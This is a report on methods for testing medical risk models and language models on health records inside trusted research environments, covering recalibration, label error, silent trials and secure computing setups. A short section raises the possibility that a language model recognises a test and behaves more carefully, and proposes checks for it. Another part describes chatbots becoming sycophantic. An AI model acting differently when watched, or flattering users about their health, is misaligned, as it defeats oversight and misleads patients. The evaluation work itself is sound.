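An evaluator should report the frozen model's results before recalibrating it. The evaluator should then calculate the correction on one set of local patients and run the final test on another, because a correction will look too good on the patients used to calculate it.

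### Swedish suicide models in Finland

In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) built two models on Swedish national registers and applied them to Finnish registers without changing the coefficients. The models predict suicide within 12 months of a hospital admission or specialist appointment. One is for people with schizophrenia and related disorders (52,117 patients in the Finnish test), and the other is for people with bipolar disorder (30,444 patients).

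For schizophrenia, the AUROC was 0.67 in Sweden, after a correction for testing the model on the patients used to build it, and 0.68 in Finland. For bipolar disorder, it fell from 0.80 in Sweden to 0.77 in Finland.

Only the schizophrenia model consistently overstated risk in Finland, where 0.7% of these patients died by suicide within the year, compared with 0.9% in Sweden. The correction (a = −0.165) multiplies everyone's odds by 0.85, which lowers a predicted risk of 2% to 1.7%. The bipolar model needed no such correction, although the same team built both models from the same registers, so good calibration in one would not have been reliable evidence of good calibration in the other.

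Yu and colleagues describe calibration as generally good, but the schizophrenia model's average error of 0.13 percentage points was almost a fifth of the average risk of 0.7%. Errors were largest for patients with high predicted risks. The schizophrenia model's largest error was 5.2 percentage points. Recalibration reduced it to 4.3, and capping predictions at 5% reduced it further to 3.2.

*Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland*, an earlier test, found the same weakness in the previous version of the tool, which overstated risk for the 1.3% of patients whose predicted risk was above 5%. The tool's online calculator therefore shows these patients' risk only as "more than 5%".

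The evidence from England is regional. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues took a Swedish tool for predicting suicide after self-harm and tested it on patients who came to one large hospital between 2000 and 2018 (*External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, 2026).

Recalibration does not always work. In Stockholm's regional records, an international equation for predicting kidney failure ranked patients well but understated the five-year risk in every group. A version recalibrated for Sweden came closer but still understated the risk, according to *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm*.

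### Coding, care pathways and disease frequency

A disease can appear more common in one country's records because more people have it, because doctors record it more often, or because the dataset includes the clinics that treat it. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* (Detrois, Hartonen and colleagues, 2025) compared 845,929 biobank participants in Finland, Estonia and the UK. Over eight years, 12.3% of the Estonians received a new diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis, compared with 4.8% of the Finns and 3.6% of the British participants.

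Knee arthritis appears three times as common in the Estonian data, probably because they include diagnoses from GPs, who treat many people with sore knees, while the Finnish and British data came from hospitals. An evaluator could recalibrate a Finnish model until its predictions matched the Estonian total, but this would hide that the two datasets cover different groups of patients.

The models' inputs also differed between countries. The researchers built simple scores for 13 diseases by giving each past diagnosis a weight. Of the 234 diagnosis groups found in at least 1% of participants in at least one country, only 48 were that common in all three. If a diagnosis used by a model did not appear in another country's data, it added nothing to the score there. Tobacco use disorder, for example, was one of the best predictors of depression in the UK but was rare in the Finnish records.

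Most of the scores still predicted disease abroad, though usually less well than scores trained locally. Detrois and colleagues think this is because different codes can capture the same underlying problem. Migraine and disc disorders were among the strongest pain-related predictors of depression in Finland, as were back pain in the UK and nerve disorders and headaches in Estonia. Using only the diagnoses common to all three countries made the Estonian scores work better in Finland.

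Evaluators can narrow down the cause of a poor result by checking which repair helps:

- If changing a alone corrects the probabilities, the likely cause is a difference in how common the disease is or how completely the data capture it.
- If restricting the model to shared codes helps, coding is part of the problem.
- If a model trained locally does much better, the imported one learned patterns that do not hold in the new country.
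- If a local model does no better, the limit probably lies in the patients or their records.

When a model performs differently in another country, differences in care pathways are the hardest cause to isolate, because they affect both the diagnoses that go into the model and the outcomes used to evaluate it. A trusted research environment (TRE) with both GP and hospital records would let evaluators run the same model with and without the GP data and measure the difference.

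A model that passes such a test in one country may still fail in another. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration got worse as the new patients differed more from those used to build the model. Tests of imported models on the national records of Norway or Estonia are hard to find. The Estonian biobank study mainly tested how Estonian scores worked abroad, so it doesn't show how a foreign model would perform on patients in an Estonian hospital.

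## What can past records not show about a model?

In the tests of risk models, evaluators checked predictions against later diagnoses in the records. But doctors miss some diseases, and treatment prevents some of the illnesses that a model correctly predicts. A model tested on stored records also cannot ask questions, and the records cannot show what a clinician would do with its answer. Evaluators can partly correct for missed diagnoses and treatment, but they have to test a model with people, in simulations or real clinics, to find out how people respond to it.

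### When a model finds a disease that doctors missed

Primary myelofibrosis is a rare cancer that scars the bone marrow. Suppose a man has had abnormal blood counts for two years, but nobody has investigated them. If a model flags him, the evaluator counts a false alarm because his record contains no diagnosis, even though he may have the disease.

*Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis* describes a manual check of some of its model's false positives. Five of these patients did have the disease, but doctors had diagnosed it after the study's data ended, or the diagnosis code was missing or wrong. Most of the others did not have it, and in 41 cases a biopsy had ruled it out.

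*Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* tested a model that looks for cancers in pathology reports. Of 100 disagreements between the model and a hospital's cancer registry, only five were cancers that the registry had missed. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that false alarms are undiagnosed cases.

A few wrong diagnosis codes can distort a model's measured accuracy. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compared maternity records with a validated set of diagnoses. Of 3,952 women with gestational diabetes, 564 had no diagnosis in their health records, while 771 other women had a recorded diagnosis that the validated set did not support. An evaluator using the health records would measure a sensitivity of 81% for a model that identified every woman correctly, and would count 14% of its flags as false alarms.

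Past records can also distort comparisons of a model's accuracy between groups, as *TRIAGE* points out. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one ethnic group, a good model will seem to raise too many false alarms in that group, while a model that has learned to overlook the same patients will seem accurate.

One remedy is to have a panel of experts review a sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, which may have influenced the clinician in the Cheshire and Merseyside study. The sample should include cases where the model and the record agree, because a panel that reviews only disagreements will never find the patients whom both missed.

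However, experts reviewing old images may miss signs of cancer that an AI detects. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers that had received a high AI score at the previous screening. In 37 of them, the AI had marked the place where the cancer later appeared, but reviewers who knew about the cancer still saw no sign of it in the old images. Some of these matches may be luck. Among the cancers the AI had located, its mark was correct in both views of the breast for 21% of those where reviewers saw no sign or only a vague one, compared with 48% of those where they saw a clear sign.

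Longer follow-up can reveal disease that no panel would have found. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on stored images from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The images came through OPTIMAM, a research database of mammograms. Google employees were among the researchers, so the test was not independent.

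The system detected 91.3% of the cancers found at that screening. When the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, it detected 54.1%, and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The 54.1% figure is fairer for comparing AI with people, because short follow-up favours human readers, as in the Swedish mammogram tests. Without the longer follow-up, the system's flags for about 280 women whose cancers were diagnosed later would all have counted as false alarms.

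*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a woman with a high AI score as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds. But requiring long follow-up skews the sample towards people who keep attending. Kelly and colleagues excluded women under 67 who had neither a later screening visit nor a recorded cancer, and acknowledged that this may have removed women who struggle to attend.

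### When treatment prevents the predicted illness

At 2 pm, a model warns that a patient with pneumonia is likely to develop septic shock. The doctor, who has not seen the warning, gives antibiotics at 3 pm and the patient recovers. The record shows no septic shock, so the evaluator marks a correct warning as wrong.

The opposite error occurs if the evaluator gives the model the record as it stood at 4 pm. The model can then use the antibiotic order as a sign that the doctor was already worried. McKinney and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to give the model only the data available at the relevant point in the patient's care.

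Treatment can also make an accurate risk score look miscalibrated. In an invented example, a model correctly predicts that 12% of a group of 1,000 people would have a heart attack within ten years without treatment. If doctors give 800 of them statins, which cut their risk by a quarter, the records would be expected to show fewer heart attacks than the model predicted.

| | People | Risk | Heart attacks |
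|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 9% | 72 |
| Untreated | 200 | 12% | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.6% | 96 |

The model predicted 120 heart attacks, but 96 occurred. An evaluator who recalibrated the model to match the records would lower the group's predicted risk to 9.6%. If doctors offered statins only to people with a predicted risk above 10%, they would stop treating this group, and the number of heart attacks would rise to 120.

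Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened under different treatment. For example, evaluators can test the model on untreated patients only, giving extra weight to those who resemble the treated ones. This works only if the records contain every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others. A doctor may have given antibiotics because a patient looked grey and confused, signs that a coded record rarely captures.

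*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) deals with people who start or stop treatment during follow-up. When the researchers changed the assumed treatment effect by 10% or 20%, the model's measured performance barely changed. One reason they give is that most people in the study were at low risk and unlikely to receive treatment. The result is therefore less reassuring for a hospital ward, where doctors treat almost everyone who looks seriously ill.

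Changes in treatment over time cause similar errors. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) discusses a model that predicts swallowing problems after radiotherapy. Dose planning has improved, so the model may overstate the risk for newer patients.

*AI as an intervention* suggests off-policy evaluation for models that recommend treatments. This method uses past decisions to estimate how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the model's advice. It relies on similar patients whose doctors happened to do what the model recommends, so it cannot assess a recommendation if no similar patient was treated that way.

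### Questions that a stored record cannot answer

A 58-year-old woman tells her GP that she gets breathless on the stairs. A careful doctor would ask whether she wakes at night gasping for air and might order a blood test for heart failure. A language model working from her stored record could request the same information, but an evaluator can provide only what the record contains. If the GP suspected asthma and never ordered the blood test, there is no result to give. A model that guesses asthma may then score higher than one that requests the test, because asthma is the recorded diagnosis.

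The model in the Cheshire and Merseyside study, which often acted before finding out more, likewise had nobody to ask.

Evaluators could simulate the patient by giving the woman's record to a second language model, which would answer questions as if it were her. But this model has to invent whatever the record lacks, including whether she wakes at night. If it invents the answer "no", asking her about waking at night looks pointless, even though the question was sensible. McKinney and colleagues note that simulated patients usually need their own validation. Evaluators could check the second model by hiding some known facts from it and counting how often it invents something that contradicts them.

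Simulations can also include real clinicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians could suggest up to three diagnoses per consultation. They included the correct diagnosis in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. After adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The study shows that the AI's advice changed doctors' decisions, but because the patients were simulated, it could not measure whether those decisions affected patients' health.

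### Barriers to testing health chatbots

Chatbots that patients use at home are harder still to test on records, because what the patient says affects the advice. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users instead of correcting them. They simulated users with different locations, browsing histories, beliefs and social circumstances. Their paper describes five barriers to testing the chatbots but gives no scores for them.

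| Barrier | What the researchers found | Would a TRE remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question design | Factual questions got stable answers, which hid sycophancy that emerged over longer conversations | No. Health records do not contain these conversations |
| User profiles | Companies do not disclose whether location, cookies or past chats affect the answers, and researchers cannot fully reset a chatbot | Partly. Evaluators would control the inputs, but would lose the personalisation that ordinary users get |
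| Technical access | Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing | Yes, if the company submits its model |
| Evaluation criteria | An accurate answer can still be too reassuring, and AI judges may favour agreeable answers | No |
| Stability over time | Models changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test | Yes for the version submitted, but the public version could change the next day |

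An evaluator may want to know how a chatbot responds to a man who keeps insisting that his chest pain is only indigestion. The chatbot might urge him to get help, or it might gradually come to agree with him. A TRE could supply realistic medical histories of people with chest pain and show which of them were having heart attacks, but researchers would still have to write the man's side of the conversation and decide how firm the chatbot should be.

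A TRE could therefore test the model behind a chatbot, but not the personalised product on a patient's phone. To make that product testable, Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to disclose what affects their chatbots' answers, label each version and let independent researchers test at scale.

### Could a model recognise a test?

A model might be more careful when it recognises that someone is testing it. Gorijavolu and colleagues raise this possibility, citing Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they give no example involving health advice.

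A test in a TRE would contain many clues that it is a test, such as codes in place of names, missing dates and identical instructions for every case. A language model could react to these clues, but a simple risk score cannot, because it uses only a fixed list of inputs.

Evaluators could present the same records twice, formatted once like a test and once like the hospital's live system. If the answers differed, the test score would be unreliable. Similar answers would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Silent running gives a better comparison, because the model receives current patients' data through the hospital's usual systems.

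### How clinicians respond to a model

In NHS breast screening, much of a model's benefit can be lost between its answer and the final decision. Two people normally read each mammogram. In a step called arbitration, other readers then settle disagreements and, at some centres, review every proposed recall. Using past readings, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with Google's system would raise the cancer detection rate by 18% to 20% before arbitration.

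In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then asked 22 readers to arbitrate real cases from two of the same services. After arbitration, the detection rate with AI was 7.8 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The arbitrators removed most of the AI's advantage on cancers that were hard to see. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

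The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer, but they also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. The cancer's location was known in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators often had good reason to doubt it.

Clinicians may also stop using a tool. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK GP practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices given stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). By then, 70% of those given stethoscopes had stopped using them or rarely used them, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*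 (2026). The researchers blamed the extra steps and poor links with the record system.

Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* emphasised a more favourable result. Patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as those who were not. But doctors chose whom to examine, and probably picked patients they already thought might have heart problems. Comparing the randomly assigned practices avoids this bias. The trial also shows another use for TREs. Its researchers took the diagnoses from an NHS secure data environment instead of following up 1.5 million patients themselves.

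The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images, and switched to its answer in 79% of those cases. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

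That result depends on the AI being right most of the time. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, included no cases in which the AI was wrong, so it could not measure automation bias. A retrospective test in a TRE could find a model's real mistakes. Researchers could then mix these into a set of cases and see how many of them clinicians catch.

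### Silent running

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system in a secure cloud environment on 9,266 cases from 12 London screening sites, without showing its answers to staff. With thresholds based on older images, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team changed the thresholds after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

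Kelly and colleagues suspected that the problem came from newer machines, changes in how people read the images and a different mix of patients. The data used to set the thresholds were about eight years old. A trusted research environment (TRE) with recent images could have revealed much of the problem, which did not depend on anyone seeing the AI's answers.

In a silent run, the model processes live data but clinicians do not see its warnings. The model cannot use information that arrives later, because that information does not exist yet. But clinicians still treat patients, and treatment may prevent the event the model predicted, so a correct warning can look false. *Transforming sepsis management* also raises the ethical difficulty of withholding a warning that might have helped someone.

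Many silent runs are less thorough than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's answers against what was wrong with the patients. There are still no formal guidelines for these tests, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

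### What the MASAI trial added

MASAI was a randomised trial of AI in routine breast screening at four sites in Sweden. Half the women had standard reading by two radiologists. For the other half, AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

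| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a trial that mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower than with standard screening, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, so the AI passed narrowly. Because the interval includes increases, the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It does show that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

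Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish between these possibilities.

MASAI measured the combined effect of the AI and the radiologists who used it, which a test on stored mammograms could not have done. The Norwegian test, for example, could not show how many of the women with interval cancers flagged by the AI would have been called back by radiologists.

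However, the MASAI trial covered only one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one country. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity. The London eye-screening test could compare eight systems across ethnic groups because it used stored images. Trials are also slow. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, almost five years before its final results.

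Earlier detection does not always improve patients' health. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that, in trials, AI that reads heart tracings detected more disease early but did not reduce deaths. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI in routine use. Only two of them measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

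### Claims that a retrospective test can support

A retrospective test can show how a fixed version of a model responds to a particular set of records. It can show how often the model flags recorded disease, whether it performs equally well across groups, how consistent its answers are, and whether another model does better on the same cases.

Testing a model on past records can provide strong evidence of danger. A model that recommends stopping an essential drug for a patient in a stored record may well do the same for a similar patient in a clinic. A good score is weaker evidence of safety, because clinicians may use the model differently, patients may argue with it, and a language model may have recognised the test.

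Past records alone cannot support claims about undiagnosed disease, which also need long follow-up or a blinded panel. Claims about untreated risk depend on causal assumptions that the evaluator should state. The NHS mammography records support the claim that Google's system flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers, but not that using the system would have led to earlier diagnoses for those women.

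## How can a model be run on records that may not leave?

The operator of a trusted research environment (TRE) cannot send patients' records to an AI company. The company may refuse to hand over its model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. An evaluator therefore has to run the model on the records without revealing the records to the company or the weights to the operator.

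Language models make this harder because the prompt contains the patient's record and the answer often repeats parts of it. Anyone who can read the prompts can therefore read the records, even without access to the database.

### Software in an offline container

In the London eye-screening test, each company packed its software into a container that ran offline in a purpose-built trusted research environment (TRE). The companies never saw the records, but whoever runs the server in such a test has a copy of the software and could try to extract the model's weights. Encrypting the weights protects them only until the program starts, because an ordinary computer must hold them decrypted in memory to run the model. The company therefore relies mainly on a confidentiality agreement.

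The TRE takes a risk too, because a container is hard to inspect. Without an internet connection, the program inside cannot send records out, but a malicious one could hide information in its outputs. For example, a risk score with ten decimal places could hold a patient's date of birth in its last eight digits. Rounding scores to two decimal places leaves much less room for hidden information. Calculating the results inside the TRE and releasing only totals is safer still.

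Operators disagree about how far to restrict the software that users bring in. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) wrote *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that prepares guidance on the European Health Data Space (EHDS). They argue that it should not matter what software users install, because the operator should isolate each project so well that a harmful program can damage only that project's workspace. But they add that an operator who rents computers from a public cloud company may not trust the underlying systems enough to allow this, and may limit users to preinstalled software. The operator of one national environment could therefore reject a container that another operator accepts.

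### An open-weight model on the TRE's own processors

If a developer has already published a model's weights, only the records need protection. In the regional TRE for Cheshire and Merseyside, Normand and colleagues used two virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One prepared the records. The other had two Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and ran the language model with vLLM, an open-source program. The clinician marked the answers in an application that also ran inside the TRE, so the prompts, answers and marks all stayed there.

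The team's access began on 8 June 2025, but OpenAI did not release gpt-oss-120b until August, so the team must have brought the model in partway through the project. An approval that named every model at the outset would have limited the researchers to older ones.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had much less computing power for *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, which describes a system that wrote exercise plans for 400 people with cancer or stroke. They worked in the Researcher Workbench of All of Us, a national US research programme that links volunteers' health records, survey answers and activity-tracker data. The programme's limits on exporting data ruled out commercial models reached over the internet, and the available memory and speed ruled out large open-weight models. The team chose Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, less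 than a tenth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

This choice limited what the study could establish. Clinicians reviewed 80 of the plans. They accepted 37 as written, accepted 35 with changes, and rejected 8. They often complained that a plan left out a recommended type of exercise, such as strength training. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the small model or the design of their system caused these problems.

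Open-weight models carry some security risk, because certain file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. An operator can require formats that hold only numbers. A more basic problem is that testing an open-weight model reveals little about a product built on a different model, which may be what a hospital wants to buy.

### A commercial model in a ring-fenced cloud

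A cloud company can run a commercial model in a data centre in an agreed country and give the TRE a private connection to it. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The TRE's operator opens a connection to the model and blocks all other outside traffic.
2. The evaluator's program sends one patient's record through the connection as part of a prompt.
3. The cloud company's machines run the model and return the answer.
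4. The program stores the answer in the TRE, and the cloud company deletes the prompt.

The developer keeps its weights, but the records leave the TRE's own computers. Encryption protects the records in transit, but the machines that run the model normally have to decrypt them. Cloud companies often store prompts for a while to detect misuse, and their staff may read some of them. A stored prompt could also end up in a later model's training data. The TRE therefore needs a contract under which the company turns off both prompt storage and staff review.

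Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust allowed this kind of connection from its own secure data environment when Carenzo and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft discharge summaries. The environment served one trust, so this is weak evidence about what a national operator would accept for a whole country's records.

European rules leave some room for connecting a project workspace to machines that run the model. Lehväslaiho and colleagues rule out open connections in workspaces but accept secure ones that an operator opens deliberately. Under the European Health Data Space, users may process records only in a secure processing environment, so the machines running the model would presumably have to count as part of that environment and undergo the same audits.

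Lehväslaiho and colleagues also want governments to reassess cloud companies that are subject to foreign laws. Their example is the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Storing data in Finland or Ireland does not remove that risk if an American company controls the data centre.

### Code that runs without the researcher seeing the records

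OpenSAFELY, the platform for NHS records, keeps researchers away from individual records. A researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on invented records with the same structure. The platform then runs the code where the real GP records are stored. The researcher sees only summary results, which staff check before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code, so outsiders can see what the researcher did.

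This works well for a published risk score, because the program can calculate each patient's risk, look up what happened later and return a table. It is a poor fit for a secret model because publishing the code would reveal any weights included in it.

Testing medication reviews without access to individual cases would also work poorly, because the Cheshire and Merseyside team would then have known how often the model recommended a change but not whether the change was dangerous. Even for a risk score, code that works on invented records can go wrong on real ones, for example because a laboratory reports results in different units.

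### Federated testing at several sites

In federated testing, the model travels to several sites and each site sends back only its results. MedPerf, an open-source platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, organises such tests for medical AI:

1. The organisers define the task and supply one program that prepares the data and another that calculates the scores.
2. Each hospital prepares its own data and registers a description of them on a central server.
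3. Each hospital downloads the model in a container and runs it locally.
4. The scoring program compares the model's answers with the hospital's reference standard.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to send them to the server.

The records stay at each hospital, but every hospital receives a copy of the model, so the developer has to trust more people with it. The hospitals must also prepare their data in the same way, or differences in the model's scores between sites may come from the data preparation rather than the model.

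A model's overall sensitivity across hospitals is calculated from their combined case counts. If the model detects 90 of 100 cases at one hospital and 30 of 50 at another, its overall sensitivity is 120 ÷ 150, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages would give 75%. An overall AUROC is harder to obtain because it also depends on comparisons between patients at different hospitals. The hospitals would need to send back the numbers of patients with and without the disease in each band of scores.

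Rules on small numbers can also block results that would be safe to publish if combined. Suppose three sites each find that the model missed 7 cases in one ethnic group. Under NHS England's rule against counts below 10, no site could release its figure, although the total of 21 would pass. The sites could avoid this by combining their counts in a secure environment before anyone checks them for release.

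Lehväslaiho and colleagues distinguish federated analysis, in which each SPE returns anonymous results, from federated learning, in which SPEs exchange updates to a model during training. Because these updates can reveal information about patients, the researchers want them kept within a network of mutually trusted SPEs. Testing a finished model needs only federated analysis, provided each site returns anonymous totals. The EHDS does not require SPEs to offer either method.

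The TEHDAS2 proposal would also require one data permit to cover all the records in a federated project. Users would have to log in to an SPE to start a run, because an outside program could not control the processing. A MedPerf-style test might therefore need changes before it could run across the Nordic countries.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and software even from the people who run the computer. It could let a developer send its weights to a TRE without trusting the operator:

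1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, which it keeps encrypted so that the computer's administrators cannot read it.
2. The operator loads a test program that both sides have already inspected.
3. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of that program, a step called attestation.
4. The TRE and the developer each check the fingerprint. If it matches the agreed program, the TRE sends the key to the records and the developer sends the key to the weights.
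5. The program runs the model on the records and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

Neither side then has to show its records or weights to the other, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from a chip's protected areas, for instance by measuring how long calculations take. A mistake in the agreed program could also expose the records or the weights, and the hardware would not detect the mistake.

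Confidential computing also makes faults harder to fix, because nobody can look inside the running program. Several companies in the London test needed repeated rounds of debugging, which would have taken longer under those conditions. Some GPUs, including the H100, support confidential computing, so it can work for language models as well as small risk scores.

### Who can see what

The table assumes that everyone follows the rules. "Evaluators" means the approved people who run the test.

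| Arrangement | Who can see the records | Who holds the weights | Who can see prompts and answers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline container | Evaluators and TRE staff | Developer and TRE | Evaluators and TRE staff | Someone copies the software, or the software hides data in its answers |
| Open-weight model | Evaluators and TRE staff | Anyone | Evaluators and TRE staff | The model differs from the product that a hospital would use |
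| Ring-fenced commercial model | Evaluators and TRE staff; the cloud company's machines process the records they send | Developer and cloud company | Evaluators; the cloud company handles them under contract | The cloud company stores or reads the prompts |
| Submitted code (OpenSAFELY) | A few platform staff | Anyone, if the published code contains them | Researchers see only summary results | Errors in individual cases go unnoticed |
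| Federated testing (MedPerf) | Each site's own staff | Developer and every site | Each site's own staff | Sites prepare their data differently, or one of them leaks the model |
| Confidential computing | The TRE | Developer | Nobody, unless the agreed program releases them | A flaw in the chip or the program exposes both secrets |

For an image reader or risk score, prompts and answers mean the model's input and output.

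### Why a frontier model is the hardest case

Developers usually offer frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, only through their own services or those of a few cloud companies. That rules out the open-weight route. A developer is also unlikely to put its most valuable weights in a container that dozens of hospitals can download.

Testing a model through its ordinary internet service would require the evaluator to send whole medical histories to the developer, one per prompt. TREs exist largely to stop custodians from sending out patient-level records. A ring-fenced copy of the model reduces the danger, but it may not behave like the version clinicians use. The public service may add hidden instructions, search tools or safety filters, and the cloud service may have its own filters, like the one that blocked some prompts at Imperial.

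Moving the weights into a trusted research environment (TRE) under confidential computing would solve more of the problem, but it would need far larger machines. Developers rarely disclose the size of frontier models, but a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each would need 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights alone. That would require at least 13 H100 GPUs with 80 GB each.

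Researchers could also keep the records inside the TRE and send out only text derived from them. Li and colleagues used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family to grade their exercise plans. They gave it each plan and a list of safety limits, but not the participant's record. Such a list can still disclose health information, for instance if it forbids balance exercises because a drug has damaged someone's nerves. The TRE would have to decide whether to release that text. This approach also uses the commercial model to grade plans, so it does not show how well the model would handle the records themselves.

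### Graphics processors

A simple formula gives the memory needed for a model's weights:

Memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than two H100s can hold. OpenAI supplies most of gpt-oss-120b's weights compressed to about 4 bits each, which reduces the total to roughly 60 GB. Qwen3.5-9B needs 18 GB at 16 bits.

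Long records need more memory and may not fit into a prompt. Patients in the Cheshire and Merseyside dataset had a median of 666 GP entries, but one had 31,438. If each entry took 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), the median history would be about 13,000 tokens and the longest about 630,000. gpt-oss-120b can process at most about 131,000 tokens at once. An evaluator would have to shorten the longest histories, which often belong to the sickest patients, and should report how they did so.

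Speed matters more as a test grows. At one second per patient, a model would process 277 patients in less than five minutes, but all 2.1 million adults in the dataset would take about 25 days. Running the model ten times on every record to measure consistency would take most of a year, unless the evaluator used more processors or tested only a sample.

Many TREs give each team a virtual desktop, which suits statistics better than large models. Finland's national computing centre, CSC, is trying to connect its secure desktop to a supercomputer. Lehväslaiho and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at CSC, describe how this works. A user submits a job from the desktop, and the system copies the files it needs to a dedicated part of the supercomputer. It isolates that part while the job runs, sends back encrypted results and then erases all traces. In February 2026 the service was still in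 early user testing. If it works, a national environment could offer powerful processors without reserving them for each project.

Evaluators should ask about processors before they apply for data. *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) advises applicants under the EHDS to check early whether their analysis is feasible in an SPE. Applicants can propose a particular SPE, with reasons, and the choice becomes part of the data permit.

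### Fixed versions and outside tools

A test result applies to one version of a model, so the evaluator needs to record which version was tested. For a container or an open-weight model, a digital fingerprint of the file is enough to show later that nobody changed it. For a cloud service, the evaluator has to rely on the company's version label, and the company may withdraw that version before anyone can repeat the test.

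The same weights can still give different answers if the model's settings include an element of chance. Normand and colleagues kept their model's default settings, which do. Li and colleagues made their model always choose the most likely next token. That makes a test easier to repeat, but it hides inconsistency that patients would be exposed to if the hospital's version uses random sampling. Evaluators should therefore use the settings planned for the clinic.

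The TRE's own updates can also change results. Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend that operators check how each update would affect current projects before installing it. An evaluation should also record the versions of the surrounding software.

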